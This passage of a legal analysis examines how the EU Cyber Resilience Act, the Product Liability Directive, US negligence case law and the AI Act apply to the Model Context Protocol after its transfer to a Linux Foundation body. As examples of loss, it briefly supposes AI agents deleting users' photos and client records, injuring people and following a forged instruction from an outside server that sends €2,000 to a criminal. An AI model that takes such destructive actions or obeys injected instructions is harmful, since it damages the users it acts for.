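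For fifteen months, authorities will receive mandatory reports about a flawed SDK only from companies whose products contain it. The SDK's publisher may know more, including which other products are at risk, but does not have to report it. It could report voluntarily, though the EU's reporting platform launched without a way to do so. OpenSSF expects manufacturers that trace an exploited flaw to an open-source component to contact the component's maintainers or steward for help, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the report.

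### What passes to integrators

The Act relies on manufacturers that build free components into their products to do most of what it does not require of stewards. Article 13(5) obliges them to exercise due diligence so that third-party components do not compromise their product's security. The rule expressly includes open-source components that are not on the market. The amount of checking required depends on the component's risk. According to recital 34, a manufacturer might look for a CE mark, check the component's history of security updates, search vulnerability databases or run extra tests.

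A steward's software cannot carry a CE mark, so an integrator using an MCP SDK would have to check the SDK's update history, search vulnerability databases and run its own tests. The voluntary attestation schemes that the Act allows may eventually provide a substitute for the mark. An SDK that passes instructions from outside servers to a model with access to a payment tool seems to need testing, while one in a music editor may need much less scrutiny.

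Integrators also have to deal with flaws that appear later. Article 13(8) requires a manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, throughout the support period, which is at least five years unless the product is likely to be used for less time. The duty applies even if somebody else wrote the faulty code, the code was free or its maintainers have moved on to other work. The manufacturer can install a corrected version, write its own patch or remove the component, but it can't leave the vulnerability alone just because the upstream project hasn't fixed it.

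When a manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to tell whoever maintains the component and, if it has written a fix, to share the relevant code or documentation with them. The Act partly addresses the free-rider problem in the earlier example of the 200 integrators. Once it fully applies, every integrator with a product on the EU market will have to deal with the flaw in that product, so none can lawfully save money by ignoring it. A patch that one integrator shares with the maintainer may then help the others.

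The rule could also encourage integrators to wait, since each knows that a competitor may have to hand over a fix first. The duty to repair one's own product without delay limits how long anyone can wait, but there is no separate deadline for handing over the fix. Rico (2026), in *Minutes from the Cyber Resilience SIG meeting on 2026-08-17*, recorded continuing concern about this among participants in the Eclipse Foundation's compliance group. An integrator could secure its own product quickly and leave the maintainers, and everyone else who depends on them, waiting for the code.

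An integrator's duties cover only its own product. According to the Commission's draft, manufacturers are not responsible for whether an open-source component itself complies with the Act, even if they contribute code to it. Not every user of an SDK is a manufacturer. A company that builds an MCP server solely for its own staff is probably not supplying a product to anyone, so Article 13 would not require it to check the SDK, though it may have strong business reasons to do so.

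### Where each layer of MCP falls

#### The specification

The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. MCP's specification is mostly English prose, so on a plain reading it isn't software and nobody can be its manufacturer or steward.

The specification also comes with a schema, a file of TypeScript code that defines the permitted messages. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* takes the definition to cover all code that lets someone give a computer instructions. The schema is a list of message formats, so it fits that description poorly. Even if it counted, it would be free open-source software, so its publisher would be a steward at most.

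A weak rule in the specification matters under the Act only once someone builds it into a product. For example, the specification might let a server accept a login token without checking that the token was meant for that server. Each manufacturer that followed this rule would have to consider the risk in its own assessment, and could not defend itself to an authority by citing the specification.

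In one of the Commission's draft examples, a product has to work with existing systems that support only a less secure protocol. Its manufacturer may use that protocol if it identifies the risks and reduces them by other means. If the product can also support a secure protocol, that one should be the default. A company selling an MCP application could use the same reasoning to stay compatible with older servers, while adding confirmation screens or restricting which tools those servers can reach.

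Many companies may therefore have to compensate for a weak rule in the specification, while none has a duty to correct it. This is an inefficient way to handle a design flaw, but the same would be true whoever published the specification. Anthropic would also have had no duty under the Act to correct the text.

#### The SDKs

The SDKs fit the steward rules well because they are free, openly available code meant for use in other companies' products. One draft example closely matches MCP's present arrangement. In it, a non-profit publishes a free SDK and ensures its maintenance, members pay fees and lend their developers, and manufacturers build products with the SDK. The non-profit is the SDK's steward, its members are not responsible for the SDK's compliance, and manufacturers that use it owe due diligence.

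#### The servers

The Act does not put all MCP servers in one class, because many different people write them. A hobbyist who publishes a free server and does not monetise it has no obligations under the Act. A company that sells a server for customers to install is a manufacturer.

A payment company that gives away a server through which customers use its paid service is harder to classify, but it would probably be a manufacturer. The server is more like the free VPN app with paid extras than the JavaScript library, because customers use it to access something the company sells. If the company published the server only as sample code in a tutorial, it would not be a manufacturer, since the draft does not treat such samples as placed on the market.

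#### Client applications and remote services

If a company markets an assistant for customers to install on a computer or phone, the assistant is a product and the company is its manufacturer. The same assistant can fall outside the Act if people use it only through a browser, because software accessed only remotely is generally not a product, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Another EU law, Directive 2022/2555, requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage security risks to their services, but it does not contain the Act's product rules.

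The Act covers remote processing if an installed product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the product's manufacturer developed the processing software or is responsible for its development. A desktop assistant that sends each request to a model on its maker's own computers seems to meet these conditions, so its maker would have to secure the remote processing as well as the app.

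Another company's remote MCP server does not count as part of a manufacturer's product, because Recital 12 excludes cloud services designed and developed outside that manufacturer's responsibility. In the earlier example of the plumber's invoice, the maker of an installed assistant would have to assess the risks of connecting to a payment company's remote server, but the server would not become part of its product. The payment company would have product duties for the server only if one of its own products, such as a banking app, needed it.

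If the assistant also ran only in a browser, the Act might impose no product duties on the businesses at either end of the connection, even though both used an MCP SDK. The SDK's steward would still have its policy and reporting duties. This gap in coverage can leave users with less protection, but it depends on where the software runs, and moving the SDK to a foundation does not widen it.

### What changed when Anthropic gave MCP away

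On the day it transferred MCP, Anthropic had no duties in force under the Act as either a manufacturer or a steward. Had it kept MCP on the same terms until December 2027, it would most likely have become the steward of the SDKs. In the closest draft example, the steward is a company that develops a component for its own products, publishes it free under its own name and maintains it while other companies build it into their products.

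One could argue that Anthropic would instead have been a manufacturer, because it sells subscriptions to Claude, which MCP makes more useful. Recital 15's description of commercial activity includes software platforms through which a supplier monetises other services. But a developer can use an MCP SDK with a competitor's model and never pay Anthropic, whereas the VPN app in the Commission's example leads users to the publisher's own paid servers. Recital 18 also requires monetisation of the component itself. The argument would be much stronger if the SDKs had worked only with Claude or required a paid Anthropic account.

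If the owner had counted as a manufacturer of the SDKs and had, say, €10 billion in worldwide turnover, it could have been fined up to €250 million, enough to make almost any repair worthwhile, whereas as a steward it could not have been fined at all. In the earlier calculation, O stood for the loss a flaw causes the donor only because it owns the protocol. On the more likely reading, that the owner was a steward, the Act adds almost nothing to O, so the transfer cannot have removed much incentive created by the Act. Compensation for victims comes under separate law.

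| Layer | If Anthropic had kept MCP | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Probably outside the Act | Probably outside the Act |
| SDKs | Anthropic as steward, with full reporting duties | Linux Foundation as probable steward, with reporting duties that depend on its involvement |
| Other people's servers | Depends on the author and how the server reaches users | No change |
| Anthropic's installed applications | Anthropic as manufacturer | No change |

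The transfer of MCP moves the steward's duties away from Anthropic. The new steward is probably the Linux Foundation, or a legal entity it uses for MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation is a directed fund, so it can't be a steward unless it is also a legal person.

Even that identification depends on the test of primary control. The Linux Foundation controls MCP's governance, which suggests that it is the steward, but the maintainers control releases and the roadmap, and as individuals they cannot be stewards. If a court gave most weight to technical control, the SDKs might have no steward. The Commission's examples make this unlikely because they treat a non-profit that publishes and sustains software as its steward even when other companies' developers do much of the work.

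The transfer could weaken reporting duties in particular. Anthropic employed the engineers who developed the SDKs, so as steward it would have had to report any exploited vulnerability it became aware of in the SDKs. The Linux Foundation has the same duty only if it supplies its own engineering help. If it handled only trademarks, governance and events, it would not have to report anything, and Anthropic's engineers could learn of an attack without either organisation having to report it as a steward. Anthropic would still have to report the flaw if it affected a product Anthropic manufactured.

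Other manufacturers would also have to report exploited flaws in their own products, so authorities might well hear about the attack, but they could hear later and from companies that knew less about the faulty code. How much is lost depends on who handles vulnerability reports and releases for MCP, and on whose systems they use. If the foundation takes on that work, it takes on the reporting duties too. A steward also has to report incidents, but only those affecting systems it provides, so a break-in on infrastructure that Anthropic still ran for the project might fall outside the foundation's duty.

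Anthropic could arguably remain a steward alongside the foundation, but an authority would need to show that the company still had primary control in practice. Anthropic promised continued investment in MCP, its employee leads the maintainers, and the Act does not expressly limit a project to one steward. However, the Commission's draft links the role to publishing and controlling the software, and it frees member companies from responsibility even when their developers contribute. Primary control would be harder to show as maintainers from other companies make more of the decisions.

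The transfer also removes one way Anthropic could later have become a manufacturer. If the company had kept the SDKs and begun to sell an enterprise edition, it would have taken on a manufacturer's full duties for that edition. A qualifying non-profit could sell the same edition and remain a steward. The transfer could therefore reduce future accountability, but only if Anthropic would have chosen to sell something it had always given away. Any company, including Anthropic, that packages the open-source code into a paid product now becomes the manufacturer of that product.

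Keeping MCP would not have tied Anthropic to it permanently, either. According to OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook*, steward status applies project by project and can change, and an organisation that stops giving a project sustained support may cease to be its steward. A manufacturer, by contrast, normally has to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years after putting a product on the market. As the owner of free SDKs, Anthropic would have had no comparable obligation and could have reduced its involvement, as the Linux Foundation can now.

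## Who can be sued when a protocol flaw causes damage

Regulators enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, but a victim who wants compensation needs a separate legal claim. In the EU, the main new basis for such a claim is the Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. In the United States, a claim against the publisher of a free protocol would probably have to rest on negligence, and the closest precedents concern blood banks, swimming pools and roof trusses.

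### Liability without fault in the EU

The Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if they took care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it, which could matter for an assistant that accepts text from outside servers.

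The Directive treats software as a product however the customer receives it, so it covers an assistant that runs only in a browser, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not. If a criminal exploits a vulnerability that made the product defective, the manufacturer still owes full compensation, though it may owe less if the victim carelessly failed to install an update.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the manufacturer still controls the software and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of a necessary security update. The Directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a company that could have replaced a flawed SDK in its assistant and did not may have to pay for the resulting damage.

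Victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could later help a victim in court. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under recital 48, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions.

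### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim for their losses under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What happens | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| An agent-controlled robot injures someone | Yes, including lost income |
| An agent wipes family photos that have no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| An agent wipes photos that the owner can download again free of charge | Usually none, because there is no material loss |
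| An agent deletes a freelancer's client records | None, because the data has a professional use |
| An attacker copies someone's private messages | None, though data protection law may provide it |
| A forged instruction sends €2,000 to a criminal | None |

The last row is the earlier plumber's invoice example. The customer has suffered pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. Recital 24 excludes such losses, so the customer has no claim under the Directive against the assistant's seller or anyone else. The rules for mixed personal and professional use differ between objects and data. A freelancer can claim for a damaged laptop that the family also uses, but not for a destroyed file that has any professional use.

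These limits exclude much of the harm that attackers could do through an agent protocol, including most theft, leaks and losses to businesses. They would apply equally if Anthropic had kept MCP.

### Free SDKs inside paid products

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. When a manufacturer builds such software into a product it sells, recital 15 makes the manufacturer, not the software's developer, liable for the software's defects. If a flaw in an MCP SDK caused a household robot to injure its owner, the robot's manufacturer would owe the owner compensation. The manufacturer could not recover that money from the SDK's publisher under the Directive, which allows recovery only from other liable parties.

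A foundation can rely on this exclusion more easily than a company can. Under recital 14, supply by a non-profit is in principle not commercial, although charging a price or taking personal data for most purposes would make it commercial. Companies get no similar presumption. Under recital 26, even some free products count as commercial, such as those a business gives away in a sponsoring campaign.

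If Anthropic had kept MCP, a victim could have argued that the company was giving away the SDKs to promote Claude. The SDKs also work with competitors' models, which would have weakened that argument, as it would under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under recital 14, putting free code in an open repository is also not commercial in itself. Anthropic would probably have won, but the question is open enough to have given a company some reason to worry. The transfer makes the victim's argument harder to make, so it may have removed a small legal risk of ownership.

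Whether the SDK's publisher is liable would matter to the victim mainly if the integrator could not pay. Suppose the robot's owner suffers €1 million in damage and the bankrupt manufacturer can pay only €100,000. If the publisher were also liable, the owner could claim the other €900,000 from it, because the Directive lets a victim demand the full amount from any liable party. If the publisher is exempt, the owner loses that money. EU member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases but are not required to.

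The trademark creates a smaller risk for the foundation. Under recital 36, an organisation that authorises others to put its trademark on a product can count as its manufacturer, because the mark suggests that the organisation made the product or accepts responsibility for it. Labelling an assistant as supporting MCP does not suggest that the Linux Foundation made it. An official seal of approval for particular servers would be riskier, although the foundation could still argue that it had not put those servers on the market.

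### Servers that users add themselves

The seller of an assistant is responsible for a third party's MCP server if the seller supplies the server or consents to its integration. Under Recital 18, merely making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands does not count as consent. A user who connects a stranger's server to an assistant therefore probably cannot hold the seller liable for defects in that server.

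The seller may still be liable for the assistant's own weaknesses, for example if the assistant lets text from any server trigger file deletion. The seller is also more exposed to liability if it presents a server as part of the assistant. European Union legislators compare this to a smart television sold with the promise of a video app. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the app even if the buyer has to download it from another company's website.

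If the assistant is reasonably safe and a hobbyist wrote the faulty server for free, the Directive may leave nobody liable. This gap comes from the exemption for non-commercial software and the limits on the seller's control, so it would exist no matter who owned MCP.

### The specification as information

The Directive excludes information from its definition of a product. Recital 13 lists media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. MCP's specification almost certainly counts as information.

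The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in its 2021 Krone judgment (C-65/20), under the older product liability directive of 1985. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical paper. Like the horseradish advice, a dangerous rule in a protocol specification causes harm only when somebody acts on it.

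The SDKs are harder to classify. Developers can read an SDK as source code, but they download it to run it, and recital 13 treats software as a product because running it can cause damage. In languages such as Python, the readable text and the working program can be the same file. A court would probably treat an SDK running inside a commercial product as software. Otherwise, manufacturers could avoid liability by using components written in those languages.

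### What injured people can use now

A directive generally cannot create duties between private parties until a member state writes it into national law. In August 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done this. Another twelve states had draft laws. Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were the furthest along of these and were likely to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven states, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. In states that miss the 9 December deadline, victims will have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

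National laws may also differ in some details. The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the rule that helps claimants who face excessive difficulties in proving their case, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

The Directive leaves national fault rules in place, and a victim who has lost only money would more likely rely on those. They vary widely. French law is relatively open to claims for pure economic loss, while German negligence law usually protects a person's body and property but not their wealth in general. The victim would also have to show that a particular defendant was careless.

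The European Commission's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive makes little difference to claims against a protocol's publisher. The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and completed it later that year. The proposal, published in September 2022, was meant to help claimants by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. But it created no new duty of care, and the presumption depended on the breach of an existing one.

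### American cases against bodies that write standards

In an American negligence case, the victim must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Organisations have no general duty to write safety standards, but one that chooses to write them may have to do so carefully. Many courts apply section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under this rule, someone who takes on a service necessary for other people's safety can be liable for physical harm if they perform it carelessly. The victim must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant took over another party's duty, or that someone relied on the service.

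The New Jersey Supreme Court found such a duty in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), after a patient contracted HIV from a transfusion in August 1984. Blood banks had no direct test for the virus at the time, but they could have used an indirect one. The association had not recommended it, despite growing evidence that blood could carry AIDS. A jury held the association responsible for 30% of the $1.35 million in damages, a share of $405,000.

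The association had not collected or supplied the blood, but it inspected and accredited its member banks. New Jersey's health department accepted the association's inspection reports in place of its own. The director of the blood centre in the case called the association's standards "basically the Bible". The court rejected the argument that the association had only taken the wrong side in a scientific debate, because a duty requires harm to be foreseeable, not certain. One judge dissented and would have made the association liable only if it had acted in bad faith.

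The Court of Appeals of Washington, in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc.* (2000), reached a similar result for a body with less formal power. The National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, had published a voluntary standard that allowed a certain diving board on a certain type of pool. A study the institute commissioned reported in 1974 that water alone could not reliably slow a diver enough. The institute kept the standard and published a brochure teaching divers to steer upwards. In 1991, a 16-year-old broke his neck diving from such a board. A jury held the institute responsible for 60% of his $11 million in damages.

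Pool companies had relied on the standard, and a manufacturer that stopped approving its boards for those pools would have lost business to competitors. The Court of Appeals of Washington called its holding narrow because the institute knew of the danger but had not changed the standard or warned consumers.

Ten years earlier, in *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990), the Supreme Court of Alabama let a similar claim against the institute go ahead. The victim had never heard of the standard, but the court held that it could be enough that the pool's manufacturer or installer had relied on it. The court also held that the institute owed a duty even though its members had agreed on the standard by consensus and the institute did not control them. It sent the case back without deciding whether the institute had been careless. According to *Trade Association Tort Liability*, a federal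 court in Florida followed this decision in a case about roofs that failed in Hurricane Andrew.

### Why other courts refused

The same institute won *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987) in the New Jersey Superior Court. A man who had dived into the shallow end of a pool complained that the institute had failed to warn people about shallow water, a hazard that existed regardless of its standards. The court described the institute as a forum for its members, with no power to make them comply.

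In *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber Co* (1999), roof trusses supplied with a trade association's instruction sheet collapsed on three carpenters. The Illinois Appellate Court refused to impose a duty on the association. In the sheet, the association had called it a guide and disclaimed responsibility for damage. The association could not make anyone follow the sheet, and the supplier had failed to pass on a newer version. A dissenting judge thought the word "guide" was misleading for a document with detailed instructions and 18 engineering drawings.

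The Illinois Appellate Court also cited a New York case in which a tyre exploded and killed a driver. The tyre and rim association owed no duty in that case because its published specifications were advisory and it did not control manufacturers.

The blood-bank association that lost in New Jersey won a California case about its conduct in the same period. Reed Smith (2000) reports that foreseeability was the plaintiff's biggest obstacle, and that the court would have found no carelessness even if the association had owed a duty.

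| Court | Danger | Body's influence over those who used its standards | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey Supreme Court | Foreseeable and severe | Inspected and accredited them | Yes |
| Court of Appeals of Washington | Known from the body's own study | Industry relied on the standard | Yes |
| Supreme Court of Alabama | Foreseeable if the standard was careless | No control over members | Yes |
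| New Jersey Superior Court | Not caused by the standards | No control over members | No |
| Illinois Appellate Court | Instructions allegedly inadequate | No control; guide with a disclaimer | No |

A duty seems most likely when a body publishes a specific safety rule, companies depend on that rule, and the body has reason to know that following it is dangerous. Control strengthens the case, as with the blood banks, but some courts do not require it. According to Heidt (2010), in *Damned for Their Judgment*, the pool institute lost in Washington and Alabama even though it made no effort to check compliance with its standards. Courts in different states can also disagree about the same organisation.

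### Whether a protocol foundation resembles the blood banks

The Linux Foundation has much less power over MCP's users than the blood-bank association had over its members. Developers do not need the foundation's permission to use the protocol, and no government relies on the foundation's inspections instead of doing its own. The foundation could also argue that it is only a forum, because it leaves technical decisions to the maintainers.

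The pool cases are a closer match. MCP's specification sets requirements for developers' software, and an integrator that departs from them may be unable to connect to other companies' products. This resembles the commercial pressure on the makers of diving boards. The official SDKs affect products more directly than a written standard does, because developers put the code straight into them. If the maintainers learned that a default setting was dangerous and responded only by advising developers to be careful, a victim could compare that advice to the pool institute's brochure.

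A victim would face two serious obstacles. First, Section 324A covers physical harm, and American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for pure economic loss between strangers. Someone whose finger was injured might therefore have a case against a protocol's publisher when the plumber's customer would not. Second, integrators make their own choices after the maintainers release the SDK. A court could blame the integrator for a missing confirmation screen, much as the Illinois court faulted the truss supplier for not passing on newer instructions.

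Had Anthropic kept MCP, it would have faced the same rules but had fewer arguments that it was only a forum. It designed the protocol, published the SDKs under its own control and could not easily have denied knowing about reported flaws. The transfer gives the protocol's owner, now the foundation, a somewhat better defence. It does not necessarily protect Anthropic, because American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. If an Anthropic engineer carelessly approved a dangerous change as part of their job, the company could be sued even though the foundation owns the project.

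A foundation's ability to pay damages may matter as much as its legal duty. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the pool institute filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2002 to avoid defending several claims over its standards. Shavell describes this problem of defendants who cannot pay. It could leave victims worse off after a protocol is transferred, even if the foundation owed them the same duty as the donor.

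Liability could also discourage foundations from certifying servers, since certification would make them more like the blood-bank association. Trade associations made this argument in Washington, and the Illinois Appellate Court gave it some weight. But the Illinois court also quoted a California decision that called a similar threat to stop inspecting products "vastly overblown", because the duty was only to do the work with reasonable care.

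### What an open-source licence can exclude

Open-source licences are written to prevent such claims. The Apache 2.0 licence supplies software "as is", without warranties, and makes the user responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. It also excludes contributors' liability for damages, including for negligence, unless the law requires otherwise, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of such exceptions. Anthropic first released MCP under the MIT licence, which has a similar disclaimer.

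These terms are strongest against the developers and companies that use the code under the licence. An integrator that spent €20,000 working round an SDK flaw would struggle to recover the money from the SDK's contributors. The Apache licence allows the integrator to offer its own customers a warranty, but only on its own responsibility, and it must protect the contributors from any resulting claims.

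The licence terms do not bind someone who never agreed to them, such as the robot's injured owner, so the disclaimer could not waive that person's negligence claim against the SDK's contributors. But the Illinois court treated the disclaimer on the truss instructions as evidence of how little the association had undertaken to do, even though the injured carpenters had not agreed to it. A foundation could cite the disclaimer in its licence for the same purpose.

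Under Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract. The robot's manufacturer therefore could not avoid paying by relying on the SDK's licence or its own terms of sale. A non-commercial SDK publisher does not need the licence's disclaimer to defend against a claim under the Directive, because the Directive does not cover its software.

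Moving MCP to a foundation changes little about who can be sued. Disclaimers protected Anthropic while it owned the protocol, and the Apache licence now protects every contributor, including Anthropic.

### Versions released before the transfer

Giving away a protocol does not cancel liability for earlier conduct. If Anthropic carelessly published a dangerous SDK version in early 2025, a victim could sue the company for negligence even if someone else owned the SDK by the time of the injury. A transfer agreement might require the foundation to reimburse Anthropic, but it could not take away the victim's claim against the company. The victim would still have to sue within the time limit and prove that Anthropic owed them a duty, which is difficult. Under the usual American rule, an organisation that acquires assets does not automatically take on the previous owner's liabilities.

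Product liability also depends on when the product reached the market. The 1985 directive still applies to products that reached it before 9 December 2026, so it would govern any claim about an SDK version that Anthropic released before the transfer. Such a claim would be weak, because the SDKs were free and it was unclear whether the directive covered software. The ten-year limit for claims runs from the date the product entered circulation, and a change of owner does not restart it.

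An integrator that in 2027 sells a new product containing a 2025 version of the SDK cannot use the older law in this way. The new Directive applies to the whole product, so the integrator is liable for the old component too.

The transfer could affect whether a donor is liable for failing to provide security updates. Under the new Directive, a manufacturer's liability for this depends on whether it can supply the updates, either itself or through someone else. A commercial donor that gave up its release accounts could argue that it could no longer supply them, while one whose employees still published the releases would have a weaker argument. For MCP, this would matter only if a court first decided that the free SDKs were commercial products.

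The foundation can also become responsible for old code. If it learned that a version Anthropic had released was dangerous and kept distributing it without a warning, a victim could sue the foundation for that decision as well as Anthropic for the original mistake.

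## What the AI Act requires of suppliers of open-source agent components

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers only AI, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive, which also cover ordinary software. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that sells a high-risk system often depends on others for its parts, so the Act requires most suppliers of those parts to agree in writing what help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. MCP was already open source while Anthropic owned it, so its transfer to a foundation probably made no difference to this exemption. The same conclusion is less certain for complete agents.

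### Why a protocol is not an AI system

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). An AI system is a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many applications. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) gives both definitions in full.

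Neither MCP's specification nor an SDK seems to meet either definition, though this is an inference from the wording and not settled law. The specification is a document, and an SDK follows fixed instructions. In the plumber example, the model chooses the mailbox search, and the SDK only formats and delivers the request.

A finished agent, by contrast, is usually an AI system because it contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. Most duties then fall on its provider, the company that develops the agent and markets it under its own name. An MCP server could also be an AI system if it ran its own model, for example to score CVs. But building an SDK into an AI system does not make the SDK one, and the Act has a separate rule for components.

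### Who has to sign a written agreement

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This matters for security because, as *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out, suppliers may know about planned changes or emerging risks that the provider cannot see. Under recital 88, suppliers do not have to give up trade secrets or intellectual property.

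The rule exempts anyone who makes a tool or component publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless that tool or component is a general-purpose AI model.

| Part of the agent | Does Article 25(4) require an agreement? |
|---|---|
| Commercial model that the company pays to use | Yes |
| General-purpose model with an open-source licence | Yes, because the exemption excludes these models |
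| MCP SDK | No |
| Paid background-check service, reached through its own MCP server | Yes |
| Free web search service that the agent calls while running | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because a search company that lets anyone send queries for free has not given them the right to copy and change its software, as an open-source licence would. Schnurr notes that such a company may not know that its service is part of a high-risk system, since the connection exists only while the agent is running. The same uncertainty about the exemption could arise with remote MCP servers. An author who publishes a server's code under an open licence is exempt for the code, but a business that runs the server for others also supplies a service, which the exemption may not cover.

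Schnurr would require agreements only from suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider about that system. Recital 88 gives this some support because it refers to parts the provider has incorporated into the system, but the Article itself has no such limit. Schnurr's paper comes from a research series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large technology suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty.

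The Act imposes no penalty on a project that publishes no documentation, but Recital 89 encourages exempt developers to document their work in established formats such as model cards and data sheets. These formats describe models and datasets, so they don't suit an SDK well. An SDK project could more usefully publish a short statement of what each version does, which checks it performs and which it leaves to the integrator.

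The provider of the hiring agent must comply with the Act even if it gets no help. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a similar imbalance between the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that use them, which have less know-how and bargaining power. With an open-source SDK, the provider can at least read and test the code without asking permission, but doing so will not tell it about a flaw that a researcher has reported privately and the maintainers have not yet fixed. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* advises builders to get enough information from model and tool providers to test the whole system. As a publisher of open-source tools, the foundation would not have to supply that information itself.

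### Whether the transfer made a difference for MCP

The exemption in Article 25(4) depends on the licence and on public access, not on the kind of organisation that owns the tool. Under recital 102, a licence is free and open-source if it lets people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software, even if they have to credit the original author. Both the MIT licence that Anthropic first used and the Apache licence that replaced it meet this description. The duty to make agreements did not yet apply in December 2025. If Anthropic had kept the SDKs on the same terms until the duty applied, the company would have had the same exemption that the foundation has now.

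Recital 103 is the main reason for doubt. According to Osborne, it excludes components that the supplier sells or otherwise monetises from the open-source exemptions, though putting code in an open repository does not by itself count as monetisation. The provider of a hiring agent could therefore reuse the argument that Anthropic monetised MCP through Claude subscriptions. If a court agreed, Anthropic would have owed agreements as MCP's owner, and the transfer would have removed that duty.

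This argument would probably fail here too, since the SDKs also work with competitors' models and a recital cannot override the plain wording of an Article. It would also be hard to apply, because Anthropic could not identify every high-risk provider among the people who download the SDKs. Monetisation still matters to regulators, though. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the Commission's guidelines on open-source models also allow some exemptions only where there is no monetisation. A foundation that sold support for an SDK could face the same question, as recital 103 has no separate test for non-profits.

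An owner can also change the licence. If Anthropic had kept MCP and released a later SDK version under a closed licence, it would have lost the exemption for that version. A foundation set up to host open projects is much less likely to do this. The transfer may therefore have removed a future duty, but only one that would have arisen if Anthropic had made MCP less open.

Anthropic still needs agreements for what it sells. For example, a company that builds a hiring agent on Claude must have one with Anthropic, because Claude is not open source. Recital 89 supports the more sensible reading of the exemption, that it covers only the open-source tools themselves. Read literally, the exemption might seem to free any company that publishes an open-source tool from all of Article 25(4), even for its closed products. The company building the hiring agent could also ask for help with MCP when it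 negotiates with Anthropic. Anthropic is not obliged to agree, and would not have been when it owned MCP.

Even without the exemption, the threat of a fine might have been weak. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added breaches of Article 25(4) to the offences punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or, for most companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But the new entry covers the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers (organisations that use an AI system), authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that supplied only an SDK would not obviously be any of these. For MCP, the AI Act therefore adds almost nothing to O, the donor's extra loss as owner.

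### Complete agents held by a foundation

Article 2(12) of the Act contains another open-source exclusion, for whole AI systems. It does not apply to systems that are marketed or put into service as high-risk systems, that fall under the Act's prohibited practices, or that fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. Those rules cover systems that interact directly with people or generate content such as text and images. Most agents do at least one of these, so the exclusion rarely applies to them. It is also irrelevant to MCP's SDKs, which are not AI systems.

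Block gave its agent framework, goose, to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). If the published version of goose counts as an AI system, the AI Act requires its provider to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider can supply its system free of charge, so Block might have been the provider before the transfer, and the Linux Foundation, which holds the trademarks of AAIF projects, might be the provider now.

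The foundation could argue that it does not place goose on the market, because the Act limits that term to commercial activity. The duty to notify users might then fall only on businesses that supply their own versions. This would weaken accountability only slightly, because the duty does not concern the security of the code. The owner's identity can therefore matter for a complete agent, even though it does not matter for a protocol.

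### Security duties that remain with others

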